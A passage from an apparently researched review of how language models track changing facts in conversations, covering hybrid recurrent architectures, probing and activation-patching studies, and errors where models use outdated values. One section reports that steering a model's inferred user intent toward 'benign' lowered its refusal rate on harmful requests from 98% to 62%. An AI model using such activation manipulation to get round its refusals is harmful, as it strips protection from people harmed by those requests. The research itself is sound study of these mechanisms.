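The factor 2 permits negative eigenvalues and makes swaps possible. Suppose two entries of the state are 4 and 2, the key is (1, −1)/√2, and αₜ and βₜ are at or very near 1. Without the 2, the matrix in parentheses replaces both entries with their average, giving 3 and 3, and the information about which was larger is lost. With the 2, it exchanges them, giving 2 and 4.

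Training can run in parallel because each update multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds a term, and a computer can combine several such updates before computing the state they apply to. A transformer can combine trades in pairs for the same reason. The computer combines updates this way during training, but in use the model updates its state once per token.

Gated DeltaNet therefore has the compact running summary that a transformer lacks. But the summary has a fixed size, so it can't hold everything in a long text. If Tom asks for the exact wording of something Mara said an hour ago, a purely recurrent model may no longer have it, whereas a transformer can look it up if it is still in the context window.

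Hybrid models combine the two. Merrill and colleagues built Olmo Hybrid by replacing three quarters of the attention layers in the design of Olmo 3, a transformer, with Gated DeltaNet layers and training the new model from scratch. They also proved that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, such a hybrid can solve problems that neither design can solve alone. For example, suppose five guests list their dietary needs and then keep trading seats, and a chatbot has to say what the person by the door can't eat. It has to track who is sitting there and then look up what that guest said in a list that may be very long.

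Small models trained on artificial versions of these tasks performed as the theory predicted. The transformer's tracking quickly got worse as the number of swaps grew, the recurrent model's recall got worse as the list grew, and only the hybrid stayed reliable when a task needed both tracking and recall.

Both full-size models have about 7 billion weights, and Olmo Hybrid trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. In early tests it trained at least as fast per token as the Olmo 3 transformer, and it reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 49% fewer tokens. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, the transformer scored slightly higher at 4,000 tokens (95.8% to 92.8%). At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid led 76.9% to 70.9% when the researchers extended both models' context windows in the same way, and it reached 85.0% with a different method. Each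 of its recurrent layers needs about 1 megabyte to store its state, however long the text is, while each attention layer they replaced needs 16 megabytes.

None of these gains show that Olmo Hybrid is better at following changes in a conversation. StateBench tested it on swaps, and it scored at chance at every length, as Olmo 3 did. The design makes it possible to track swaps, but the model apparently didn't learn to do this from ordinary training text. Other hybrids, such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, use Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues.

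Looped transformers gain depth by sending each token through the same layers several times. Some of these methods improve a trained model's reasoning without further training. But Mozer and colleagues point out that the model must still compute each new state at a greater depth than the previous one, so extra repeats only delay the point at which it runs out of depth. They report no measurements of how far looping extends tracking.

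Some researchers favor designs that send results from the upper layers back to the lower ones as the model moves through the text, which would let it keep making any kind of update indefinitely. Training such a model is slow because it can't start on one token until it has finished the one before. To speed up training, they suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding the feedback later, or passing the state forward once per sentence instead of once per token.

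## What interpretability finds: facts and beliefs looked up on demand

Complexity theory shows which methods a transformer could use to follow changing facts, but not which ones trained models use. Interpretability researchers investigate this by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One of their main tools is the probe, a small classifier they train to read a given fact from those numbers. If a probe can read "pizza place" from the vector at the end of Tom's "I'll book it", that suggests the model has worked out the current plan by then.

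### What training rewards

It isn't obvious why learning to predict the next token would lead a model to represent a restaurant booking or anyone's beliefs. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, show that the training signal has two parts. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss at position *i*, which is high if the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Later positions can read the keys and values from position *i*, so the computation there also affects the losses that come after it. Its contribution to each training update is proportional to

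∇ᵢℓᵢ + Σⱼ ∇ᵢℓⱼ, where *j* runs over the positions after *i*

Here ∇ᵢ is the gradient, which measures how a small change to the computation at position *i* would change a loss. The first term improves the prediction of the next token, and the second makes position *i* more useful to later positions. If the model computes something at "Hill Street" that helps it predict Tom's "Up the hill?", training strengthens that computation.

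Monea and colleagues argue that storing information and predicting the next token compete when the same vector has to do both. They added an extra position after each token, so that one vector stores information and the other predicts. The modified models, which ranged from 53 million to 1.7 billion weights, needed about half as much training text to match ordinary ones.

Training therefore rewards a model for storing useful information, but not for storing it in one place. For this reason, Teoh and colleagues argue that training doesn't guarantee a compact belief state. They compare transformers to Ptolemy's astronomy, which accurately predicted movements in the sky using a convoluted model. They think transformers often learn shortcuts that fit the training data but fail in unfamiliar cases.

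Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, gave storing information and predicting the next token separate weights to see what each part of the model does. At each position, some attention heads in the storing half recorded the previous token, and heads in the predicting half searched those records. If "Mill Street" has occurred earlier and "Mill" appears again, the model can find the position that recorded "Mill" as its previous token, which is the position of "Street", and predict "Street" again. When Kim let the predicting half read only the nearest 64 positions, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the models gave to the correct next token fell by about 30%. These were small models, and a record of previous tokens is far simpler than a record of a conversation.

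### Early evidence from a board game and a hidden process

The best-known early evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which placing a disc flips the opponent's discs it traps in a line. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves and reported that probes could recover the state of the board from the model's activations. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was 74% accurate at telling whether each square was black, white or empty. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by color, and a linear probe was 99% accurate.

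Scores like these need a baseline, because a probe can succeed by picking up something simpler than the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, worked out how well a classifier does if it knows who placed each disc but ignores all flips. It gets 80% of squares right, which Garg calls the floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and a probe's normalized score is the share of the distance between them that it covers:

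*U* = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The moves completely determine the board, so the ceiling is 1. For the black-and-white probe, *U* = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.3. The probe did worse than a classifier that ignores flips, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks them. But the probe for own and opposing discs covered 92% of the distance from its floor to the ceiling, so the model represents the effect of flips. The first probe failed to detect this because it classified discs by color, whereas the model represents them relative to the player whose turn it is.

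*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested for belief states in the exact sense. The researchers trained transformers on sequences from an artificial process that moves among three hidden states. Someone who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each state. The three probabilities sum to one, so each set of them is a point in a triangle, and for this process the possible points form a fractal. The researchers found a two-dimensional projection of the final layer's residual stream that closely matched this fractal. The transformers had learned to represent how likely each hidden state was, given all the tokens so far.

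In both cases, ordinary next-token training rewards a model for having the whole state ready at every position. Which Othello moves are legal depends on discs all over the board, and the best prediction of the hidden process's next token depends on all three probabilities. Predicting the next token in a conversation rarely requires the whole state. To continue after "I'll book", a model needs the pizza place but not the street the Lotus is on, which it can look up if someone asks.

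### Looking up what a character believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how models answer questions about very short stories. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The instructions say that characters have beliefs only about what they do or see themselves. The question might be what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer in five steps:

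1. It labels everything by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second.
2. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the position of "coffee". There they serve as an address, "second character, second object". Next to the address is a payload, the label "second drink".
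3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the last position before the answer, where they serve as a pointer.
4. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the payload, "second drink".
5. That label now serves as a pointer itself. It leads back to the same position and brings back the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. It is similar to a coat check, where the attendant pins half of a numbered ticket to the coat, gives the guest the other half, and later uses the guest's number to find the coat.

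The experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, chosen because all three answered more than 80% of such questions correctly. Each experiment used activation patching on 80 cases that the model got right.

In one experiment, the second run used a story in which Carla came first and filled her cup with tea. The researchers copied the vector at the last position of that run into the original run. Doing this after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector contained the drink itself. Doing it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At those layers the vector must have contained something like "the first drink", which is tea in the second story but beer in the original.

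Other replacements showed where the earlier steps take place in Llama-3-70B:

| Where the researchers replaced vectors | Layers at which this changed the answer | What the vectors contained |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects in the story, with the drinks' vectors held fixed | 20 to 34 | Order labels |
| Drinks | 33 to 38 | Address and the drink's label |
| Last position | 34 to 52 | Label of the correct drink |
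| Last position | After 56 | The drink itself |

The correct answer to what Bob believes the cup contains is "unknown", unless the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does. Then he knows it contains coffee, and the model needs another lookback. The model forms a label at the sentence about who can see whom, and a copy of this label at the question points back to that sentence. The payload seems to be Carla's order label, which would let the model use what Carla did to answer a question about Bob. Prakash and colleagues note that two-character stories can't show exactly what the payload is.

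To test this step, the researchers replaced vectors with those from a story in which Bob could see Carla. Replacing them at the sentence about visibility changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and replacing them at the question and answer changed it only after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both replacements were made together. This would be expected if an address and a pointer have to match, because changing only one breaks the match.

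The model attaches the labels to "coffee" before it reaches the question, so they can't depend on what someone asks later. To answer, the model looks up information in an index it prepared while reading. Keeping Bob's knowledge apart from Carla's is also part of managing common ground, although these stories involve only what each character believes about a drink, not what the characters believe about each other's beliefs.

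### Objects that move between boxes

The drinks in Bob and Carla's story stay the same. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses texts in which the facts change. Each text first lists the objects in seven boxes, then gives up to twelve instructions that add, remove or move objects. It ends with words such as "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue with that box's contents.

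The researchers studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B to find out whether the vector at the final "the" contains a record of every box or only of the queried one. For each of 100 possible objects, they trained one probe to tell which box it was in, if any, and another to tell whether it was in the queried box. In CodeLlama-13B, for objects that the text had mentioned, the first probes scored below 0.3 and the second about 0.9. Guessing would score about 0.12 on the first task, which has eight possible answers, and 0.5 on the second. A third set of probes could reliably tell which objects the text had mentioned. The vector therefore contained information about which objects existed, but distinguished only those in the queried box from the rest. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

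These scores exaggerate the difference, partly because the second task is easier. Most objects aren't in the queried box, so a probe can score well by usually predicting that an object is absent. The probes for the queried box detected 63% of the objects in it, and 57% of their predictions that an object was there were correct.

A fairer comparison uses the same kind of probe earlier in the text, at the box number in each instruction. Tang and colleagues used such probes to try to read the current contents of the box that the instruction had just changed. The probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually there. In Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 51% and 15%. The models apparently gather most of the information about a box's contents once the question makes clear which box matters, rather than updating a list each time the contents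 change.

The models could still work through the changes in order at that point, with one layer computing the contents after the first instruction and a higher layer computing them after the second. If so, probes should find a box's earlier contents in lower layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues found no such order and concluded that the models collect the relevant information from all the instructions in parallel. Small transformers trained only on rearrangements do combine them in stages. Tang and colleagues suspect the models differ because their texts name every object that moves. A model can copy "watch" from the instruction that puts the watch in Box 1, so it has less need to compute the intermediate contents.

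### A tag that removes too much

A model that listed every object the text mentions with a box would be wrong if someone had taken one of them out. The models avoid this error by attaching what Tang and colleagues call a remove tag. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the tag makes CodeLlama-13B less likely to list the jar later.

At both the word "jar" and the box number, probes could detect that the jar had left Box 2. When the researchers erased this information at "jar" in the lower layers, the model listed the jar again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect. The tag the model uses therefore marks the jar as gone without specifying which box it left.

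This shortcut works on the original test because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three other situations and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object, and how many of those errors disappeared when they erased the tag at whichever layer worked best.

| Situation | Errors, CodeLlama-13B | Errors, Llama-3.1-70B | Errors repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Errors repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
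|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the instruction is to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the instruction is to remove the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| An instruction removes the peach, and a later one puts it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

In the second situation, Tom and Mara might both order a salad at a restaurant, and when Tom cancels his, the chatbot drops Mara's as well. The repair works less well when an object comes back, because the model also has to put the two instructions in the right order, and erasing a tag doesn't help with that. Llama-3.1-70B made only about three errors of this kind, so its 50% repair rate means little.

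These models also did poorly on the version of the task that the researchers used for probing. CodeLlama-13B named exactly the right contents at most 29% of the time, even when the researchers left out empty boxes. Llama-3.1-70B did so at most 56% of the time, but between 57% and 91% when the prompt included two worked examples. The probes may therefore show how a model tracks objects when it tracks them badly. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may use a better method.

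### What the probes can miss

A probe at the final "the" can detect only information the model has moved to that position. In Prakash and colleagues' experiments, the information about each drink was stored at the drink's own position. A model could likewise keep a record of seven boxes across many positions and move one part of it to the end when the question arrives. Tang and colleagues also probed other single positions, such as the period at the end of the last instruction, but probing one position at a time cannot rule out a record spread across many. A linear probe can also fail because it uses the wrong labels, as did the one that sorted Othello discs by color.

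One way around this is to read many positions together. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) used stories in which people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. Qwen2.5-7B processed each story and produced a vector at the end of every sentence. A decoder had to use these vectors to work out where each object was after each sentence. This can be hard because if Mary is carrying a football, it moves with her even if the text doesn't mention it again.

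A linear probe that read each vector separately got 42% of the locations right. A more elaborate decoder got 98.1% right by estimating where each person was and who was holding each object, combining these estimates across sentences, and applying the rule that an object moves with whoever holds it.

Liu then ran a control in which the decoder received only the initial vectors for the words in each sentence, before any of the model's layers had processed them. This control, the floor in Garg's terms, scored 98.5%, higher than the decoder's original 98.1%. The decoder could evidently do the tracking itself, so its original score is no evidence that Qwen had done any. The linear probe's 42% is more informative because that probe couldn't combine sentences. It suggests that the vector at the end of a sentence doesn't contain the whole situation in an easily readable form, which agrees with Tang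 and colleagues' results.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a model uses any fact they find inside it. In CodeLlama-13B, probes could read that an object had left a particular box more accurately at the box number than at the object's name, but only the information at the name affected the answer. This is why the patching and erasing experiments are stronger evidence than any probe score. The same problem limits what one can conclude from Liu's study, which did not test how changing the model's activations would affect its answers.

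### What a model represents about the person it is talking to

A person's picture of a conversation includes the other person. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. But Garg found that a classifier that only counts short sequences in the conversation's text reaches 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model had formed a picture of the user.

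*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used conversations with real users to test whether changing a model's picture of the user changes what the model does. The researchers had a model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as education, emotional state and whether the user meant harm. They then took the vector at the conversation's last token, compressed it to 128 numbers, and added the result to the activations of a second copy of the model, which saw only the questions. They trained the compression until the second copy gave nearly the same answers as the first. The aim was to capture what the model had inferred about the user, whether or not it was true.

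They did this with three models of 7 or 8 billion weights, using about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the 128 numbers from one value of an attribute toward another, for example from male to female, changed the model's answer 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random shift of the same size. Answers about the other twelve attributes also changed 37% of the time, so the attributes weren't cleanly separate.

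The model's picture of the user also affected its behavior. When the researchers shifted its estimate of the user's intent from hostile to benign, its refusal rate on the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Shifting its estimate of the user's gender affected refusals no more than a random shift did.

Holmov and colleagues also found that conclusions from artificial conversations may not carry over to natural ones. They trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. On a measure that combines precision and recall, Llama's probes scored 0.99 on similar prompts but 0.43 on natural conversations.

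The researchers read the model's picture of the user at one position, so the experiments don't show whether it lasts from one turn to the next or how it changes over a long conversation. In a transformer, the vectors at the end of Tom's first message stay available, so later positions could read the picture of him that the model formed there. The model could also form a new picture each time from what he has written. To find out which happens, researchers could replace the vectors at the end of an early turn with those from another user's conversation, keep Tom's words the same, and see whether the model treats him differently several turns later.

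Research on emotions hints that some of these representations are short-lived. Anthropic (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that track whichever emotion is relevant at each token position and influence what the model writes. A summary on OpenAI's community forum, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, describes them as mainly local rather than persistent. If a user is upset in one message and asks about bus times in the next, the model may represent distress at the first message but not at the second. It could still retrieve the distress from the earlier message if it became relevant again.

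### Persistence and belief

On the performance reading, the lookup's failure rate is what matters, and the remove tag shows that the lookup can fail where a list organized by box would not. But this fault lies in what the models learned, since a transformer can attend to both the object and the box in an instruction. The larger model also made fewer errors in all three situations. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out intermediate steps helps too, because the information linking a removal to a particular box fades over a long text.

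On the process reading, the critics are partly right about the models in these experiments. Tang and colleagues found no sign that the models keep a compact account of all the boxes and revise it after each instruction. But a model has already linked Carla, the cup and the coffee through labels by the time it is asked about her, and those labels stay available as long as the story is in the context window.

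Lewis defined the conversational score by its role, which includes supplying the right value when the next move depends on it. In Prakash and colleagues' experiments, a representation of the right drink forms before the model answers, and replacing it changes the answer as one would predict. A critic can insist that a real belief must also exist between questions, as Tom presumably still believes that dinner is at seven while he talks about his knee. But philosophers also count as beliefs things that people aren't thinking about but could recall if asked, and the labels at "coffee" are a better match for that kind of belief.

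## Why models use outdated facts when the current one is available

A model that looks up facts on demand has to find the current version of each one. After Mara's correction, the transcript contains both "Mill Street" and "Hill Street", and a transformer can't erase the old name. If Tom asks a chatbot how to get to the Lotus and it directs him to Mill Street, it may have lost the correction after reading it, or it may have had the correction available and used the old name anyway.

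### Old values of the right variable

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied errors of this kind. In their simplest test, a list of lines repeatedly sets a variable to a new number, with unrelated lines in between, and the model has to give the latest number. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable never changed. It was right 91% of the time with two old values in a 20-line list, but only 38% of the time with eight old values in an 80-line list. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable, and these tended to be recent. When there were eight old values, 44% of these errors gave the most recent old value, compared with 12.5% expected from choosing among the eight at random.

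Larger models handled more changes. With 64 old values in a 320-line list, GPT-4o got 7 of 50 answers wrong, each time giving one of the two most recent old values. It made no mistakes on lists of the same length in which the variable never changed, so length didn't cause the errors.

The researchers then wrote dialogues of 384 exchanges in which an identifier, such as a storage bin's number, changed 256 times. GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 dialogues, even when it could write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34. These three models could reason at much greater length than GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reasoning.

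Another set of 1,200 dialogues was closer to ordinary talk. In one, a user says that visual learning works best, then switches to reading, and much later mentions that visual is no longer their choice. Asked for the user's current learning style, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual" and GPT-4o answered "reading".

In the original version of half these dialogues, the user said late in the conversation that they were "still thinking about" the old option. Qwen then gave the old option 85% of the time and GPT-4o 19%, but a person might also have taken that remark as a change of mind. When the user instead said plainly that the option was out of date, the rates fell to 25.5% for Qwen and zero for GPT-4o, so unclear wording caused many of the original errors, but not all of Qwen's. In a separate comparison, Qwen gave the old option 15% of the time when the plain remark came at least 20 messages before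 the question, and 37% when it came at most 8 messages before. GPT-4o gave no old answers in either position.

Newer models also did well when they had to act on the changes. In 24 scenarios, users kept revising their requirements for events or meetings, and the model had to book a venue, caterer and shuttle or schedule sessions. Some requirements applied to every project until someone overrode them, and some were later withdrawn. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each made the best choice on 88 to 95 of the 96 prompts. They never clearly chose a worse option, and their other responses were incomplete, missing or in the wrong format.

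### Long chains of changes

Even strong models failed when each change depended on the ones before it. Guo and colleagues wrote logs for a warehouse with 16 slots, each holding one parcel. Every entry moves the parcels in two, three or four slots around in a cycle, and the model has to ignore entries marked as canceled or as tests. After 2,048 entries, it has to name the parcel in one slot. (Half the logs described software releases instead, with the same rules.)

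OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. In nine of its 22 failures, Opus reached the 128,000-token limit before giving an answer. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given a list of the final contents instead of the log.

All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named a parcel that had been in the slot earlier, but this is weak evidence of the same failure as the old-value errors on the simpler lists. There are only 16 parcels, and the contents of each slot change hundreds of times, so nearly every parcel will have been in every slot at some point. Almost any wrong answer would therefore name a parcel that had been there before.

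These logs are more like the job trades among Tom, Mara and Joan than like the correction of a street name. No entry states what a slot now contains, so the model has to work it out. In every answer it completed, Opus described tracing the slot's contents backward through the log. In one failure that the researchers checked, it got 210 steps right and then followed the wrong slot at entry 514. At that rate, a trace through the whole log would take about 280 steps. A model that got each step right 99.8% of the time would complete

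0.998²⁸⁰ ≈ 57%

of such traces without a mistake. Opus was right in 18 of the 31 answers it completed, or 58%. Its score is therefore about what one would expect from a sound method with a very small error rate at each step.

Some log entries describe changes that take effect only later, as when Mara agrees to drive if Joan confirms. In logs with such entries, Opus answered 12 of 17 questions correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when each entry took effect as soon as it appeared. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

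### How old values outweigh the current one

In the simple lists and dialogues, the current value appears in the text, so a model only has to select it. Guo and colleagues used a probe to test whether that value was still available when the model answered. The probe took the final-layer vector at the position where the answer begins and assigned a probability to each of 21 possible values. When the models wrongly gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at most 6.4% with shuffled labels. So the current value had reached the position where the models needed it, although it was slightly harder to read there than when they answered correctly.

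Attention may explain how a model can have the current value and still give an old one. Each value gets attention in proportion to the exponential of its match score. Suppose the current value scores 2.0 and four old values each score 1.5, ignoring all other tokens. Since exp(2.0) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48, the current value gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 4 × 4.48) ≈ 29% of the attention, and the old ones together get 71%. With only one old value, the current one would get 62%. Each additional old value reduces the current value's share, even though the current value's score stays the same.

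This dilution doesn't fully explain the errors. In the example, each old value gets about 18% of the attention, so the current value still gets more than any one of them. If attention shares were answer probabilities, as in the simplified one-layer model that Guo and colleagues analyze, always picking the most probable answer would still give the current value. The researchers used this method in most of these tests, so something else must have made an old value the most probable answer.

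Repetition could lead a model to use an outdated value. If two of the four old entries are "visual", that value gets 35% of the attention, more than the current value's 29%. This fits the finding that when a dialogue mentioned an old value again near the end, at least 94% of the answers that used an old value used the repeated one.

The scores themselves can also favor an old value. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, the attention head with the most influence on the answer scored the current value 1.70 above its strongest rival when the model was right, and 0.26 below it when the model was wrong. Being more recent doesn't guarantee a higher score either. Many transformers represent distance by rotating the query and key vectors, which makes the score rise and fall in waves as the distance grows. Take a single wave that repeats every 10 tokens, so that the score at distance *d* is cos(2π*d*/10):

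| | Distance to current value | Score | Distance to old value | Score | Attention ratio, current to old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 | 0.81 | 5 | −1.00 | About 6 to 1 |
| Five tokens later | 6 | −0.81 | 10 | 1.00 | About 1 to 6 |

Real attention heads combine many waves, and a model can learn to favor recent values across the distances it usually encounters. The example shows only that this way of encoding position doesn't guarantee that preference.

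To test whether attention affects the answer, Guo and colleagues took 120 lists that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong. For each, they made a matching list in which they renamed the variable in the earlier lines, so that the old values no longer belonged to it, and the model got this version right. They used activation patching to copy parts of the successful run into the failed one. Copying the keys of the old entries closed 49% of the gap between the two runs in how strongly the model favored the current value. Copying the current entry's key widened the gap by 21%. The errors therefore came more from how well the old entries matched the question than from how the model had stored the new one.

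The researchers also redirected attention at the last position by raising the scores of the current value's tokens and lowering those of the old ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the original preference dialogues, where the ambiguous remarks help explain the low starting scores. For the last column, the researchers did not change attention but restated the current value just before the question.

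| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Current value restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 95 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 93 | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 89 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 81 | 98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47 | 92 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38 | 69 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41 | 42 | 99 |

For the first five models, the researchers adjusted the strength of the change to suit each dialogue. They used a fixed change for the last two, and it hardly helped the larger one. A separate program always had to identify the current value first, so the method tests the mechanism but isn't a practical remedy. Restating the value is more practical because a user or an app can do it without access to the model's internals.

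Redirecting a model's attention can fix an error even if attention did not cause it. Redirecting attention fixed most errors in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen, the old values' share of attention was 19 percentage points higher on wrong answers than on right ones, but in Llama the difference was about 1 point and could have been zero.

People make similar mistakes, such as writing their old address after a move. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which earlier associations compete with later ones. Guo and colleagues draw the comparison but don't claim the mechanism is the same. A person who writes the wrong address usually doesn't have the right one in front of her, whereas the models in these tests had both the outdated and the current fact in their input.

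### When a word's meaning comes too late

A model can also revert to its first guess at a word's meaning. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash advised Fred on footwear for a river bank, then told the user that Fred would very likely find an ATM there. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) reports a similar exchange with an earlier version of Gemini and proposes an explanation.

The model needs several layers to combine the word "bank" with the earlier mention of fishing. The positions in the question about the ATM go through the same layers and draw information from "bank". If they do so before its meaning is resolved, they may pick up the more common sense, a place that keeps money. Higher layers at the position of "bank" may then represent the word as a riverbank, but too late to affect the answer.

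Lepori and colleagues tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9B. In a typical prompt, they wrote "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." and asked whether the bank was a geographical feature. In a second prompt, they asked whether it was a financial institution, and the model had to answer both correctly to score. It almost always did, but its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers inserted up to five random encyclopedia sentences around the clue.

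The same thing happened with sentences about the gender of someone in a given profession, and with prompts in which a country's capital had been renamed. In the prompts about capitals, the outdated fact came from the model's training rather than the conversation.

The researchers then looked for the point after which the meaning of "bank" no longer mattered. Stopping other positions from attending to the clue hurt accuracy only when done in roughly the first half of the layers, and by about layer 20 the researchers could read the model's eventual answer from the vector at the last position. With the extra sentences, "bank" took on the right meaning at a later layer, and in some failures it never did.

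If timing is the problem, supplying the finished meaning earlier should help. Lepori and colleagues took the vector for "bank" from a higher layer and put it into a lower layer of the same run. Accuracy rose on all three kinds of prompt, and by a similar amount when they held the vector fixed through the layers in between, so the benefit didn't come from processing the word twice. Random changes to the vector helped much less. The experiments show that better timing can correct an answer, but they don't measure how often it would in practice, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers for each pair of questions and counted a success if any worked.

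*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* attributes the mistake about Fred to a fundamental limitation of the architecture, but newer models make it much less often, so the architecture doesn't make it inevitable. A model could learn to settle the meaning of "bank" in a lower layer. The positions in the question can also attend directly to "fishing pole" or to the model's own first answer.

Findings about particular models often go out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared, including trouble finding facts in the middle of a long text, and another 34% had weakened, including trouble following instructions over several turns. The experiments on attention and on "bank" used small models from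 2023 and 2024, so they are better evidence of how such errors arise than of how often current models make them.

### Changes that nobody states

People often change a plan without saying so, as Tom did when he mentioned his knee.

A study from December 2026 tested nine models on changes that an event implies, according to Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026). Barlark is a blog that a language model writes with little human supervision, and the post doesn't name the study or its researchers. The post's figures are therefore less reliable than those from the other experiments.

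When users said outright that a preference had changed, the models were almost always right. When users only mentioned an event that implied the change, as a new job might, the models were right between 2.2% and 13.3% of the time, while people were right 93.3% of the time. The models did worse than chance, which suggests that they had kept track of the original preference and systematically chose it. Some models correctly explained in their reasoning traces what the event meant for the user, but they were no more likely to act on it than models that hadn't worked it out.

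Accuracy rose by 52 percentage points when the researchers presented the task as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation. The models and the events were the same, so the architecture can't have prevented the right answers under the original framing. According to Barlark, the best predictor of failure was how much weight the interaction gave to the user's first statement. The models may have learned in training that the opening of a test sets rules they should follow.

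The gain may not mean that the models got better at judging when a preference had changed, because under the conversational framing they also began to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. In a test with 100 conversations where an event changes what the user wants and 100 where it doesn't, a model that always keeps the stated preference would get the first 100 wrong and the second 100 right. A model that always drops it would do the reverse, scoring 100 points higher on implied changes without any better judgment. Barlark gives no figures for the new errors, so it is unclear how much of the 52-point gain reflects better judgment.

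The framing also explains only part of the gap between models and people. If the gain applies to the scores above, even the best model would have reached only about 65%. Either training or architecture could explain the rest of the gap.

### Lost information and unused information

In all of these failures, the relevant text was still in the context window. When Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual", it had the right answer but failed to select it. Gemma-2-9B often had the right meaning of "bank" too, but in layers too high to be used in processing the question. In the warehouse logs, the model had to compute the current value, and one error in a long calculation made the answer wrong. When changes were implied, some models never inferred them, and others inferred them but didn't act on them.

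A few errors involve a loss inside the model. The remove tag records that a jar is gone but not which box it left. In Pythia-160M, the probability that a probe assigned to the current value fell from 0.81 just after the update to 0.35 by the time of the question, so some of the information was lost. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out a different problem with stored memories, which may contain contradictory entries with nothing to mark which is current. In that case, even perfect attention couldn't pick the right one.

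Selection errors give some support to the critics' premise about persistent state. A system that replaced "Mill Street" with "Hill Street" in a running record would have no old name left to compete with the new one. But a running record wouldn't by itself have been enough for the system to work out how Tom's knee was relevant to dinner.

A chatbot that chose the wrong name can check its answer later if the correction is still in the transcript. If Tom asks "Wasn't it Hill Street?", the chatbot can find Mara's correction and confirm that he is right. If the correction is no longer available, the chatbot can only accept his answer without checking it.

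## Long conversations, summaries and stored memory

When a conversation outgrows the context window, its oldest tokens drop out of the input. If Mara's correction is among them, the chatbot can't look it up. Sterken and Kirkpatrick call this problem context window overflow and base their main argument about architecture on it.

When earlier text leaves the context window, a pronoun may lose its referent. In "John is going to the store. He is smoking", a model can't tell who "he" is once the first sentence has gone. The model may also drift off topic, for example by giving a generic answer about carbon emissions to someone who has been discussing climate change. It may even contradict itself, for example by recommending a fix for a technical problem that conflicts with earlier advice no longer in the window. People change their minds too, but according to Sterken and Kirkpatrick, people do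 so openly, so that both speakers can revise the common ground.

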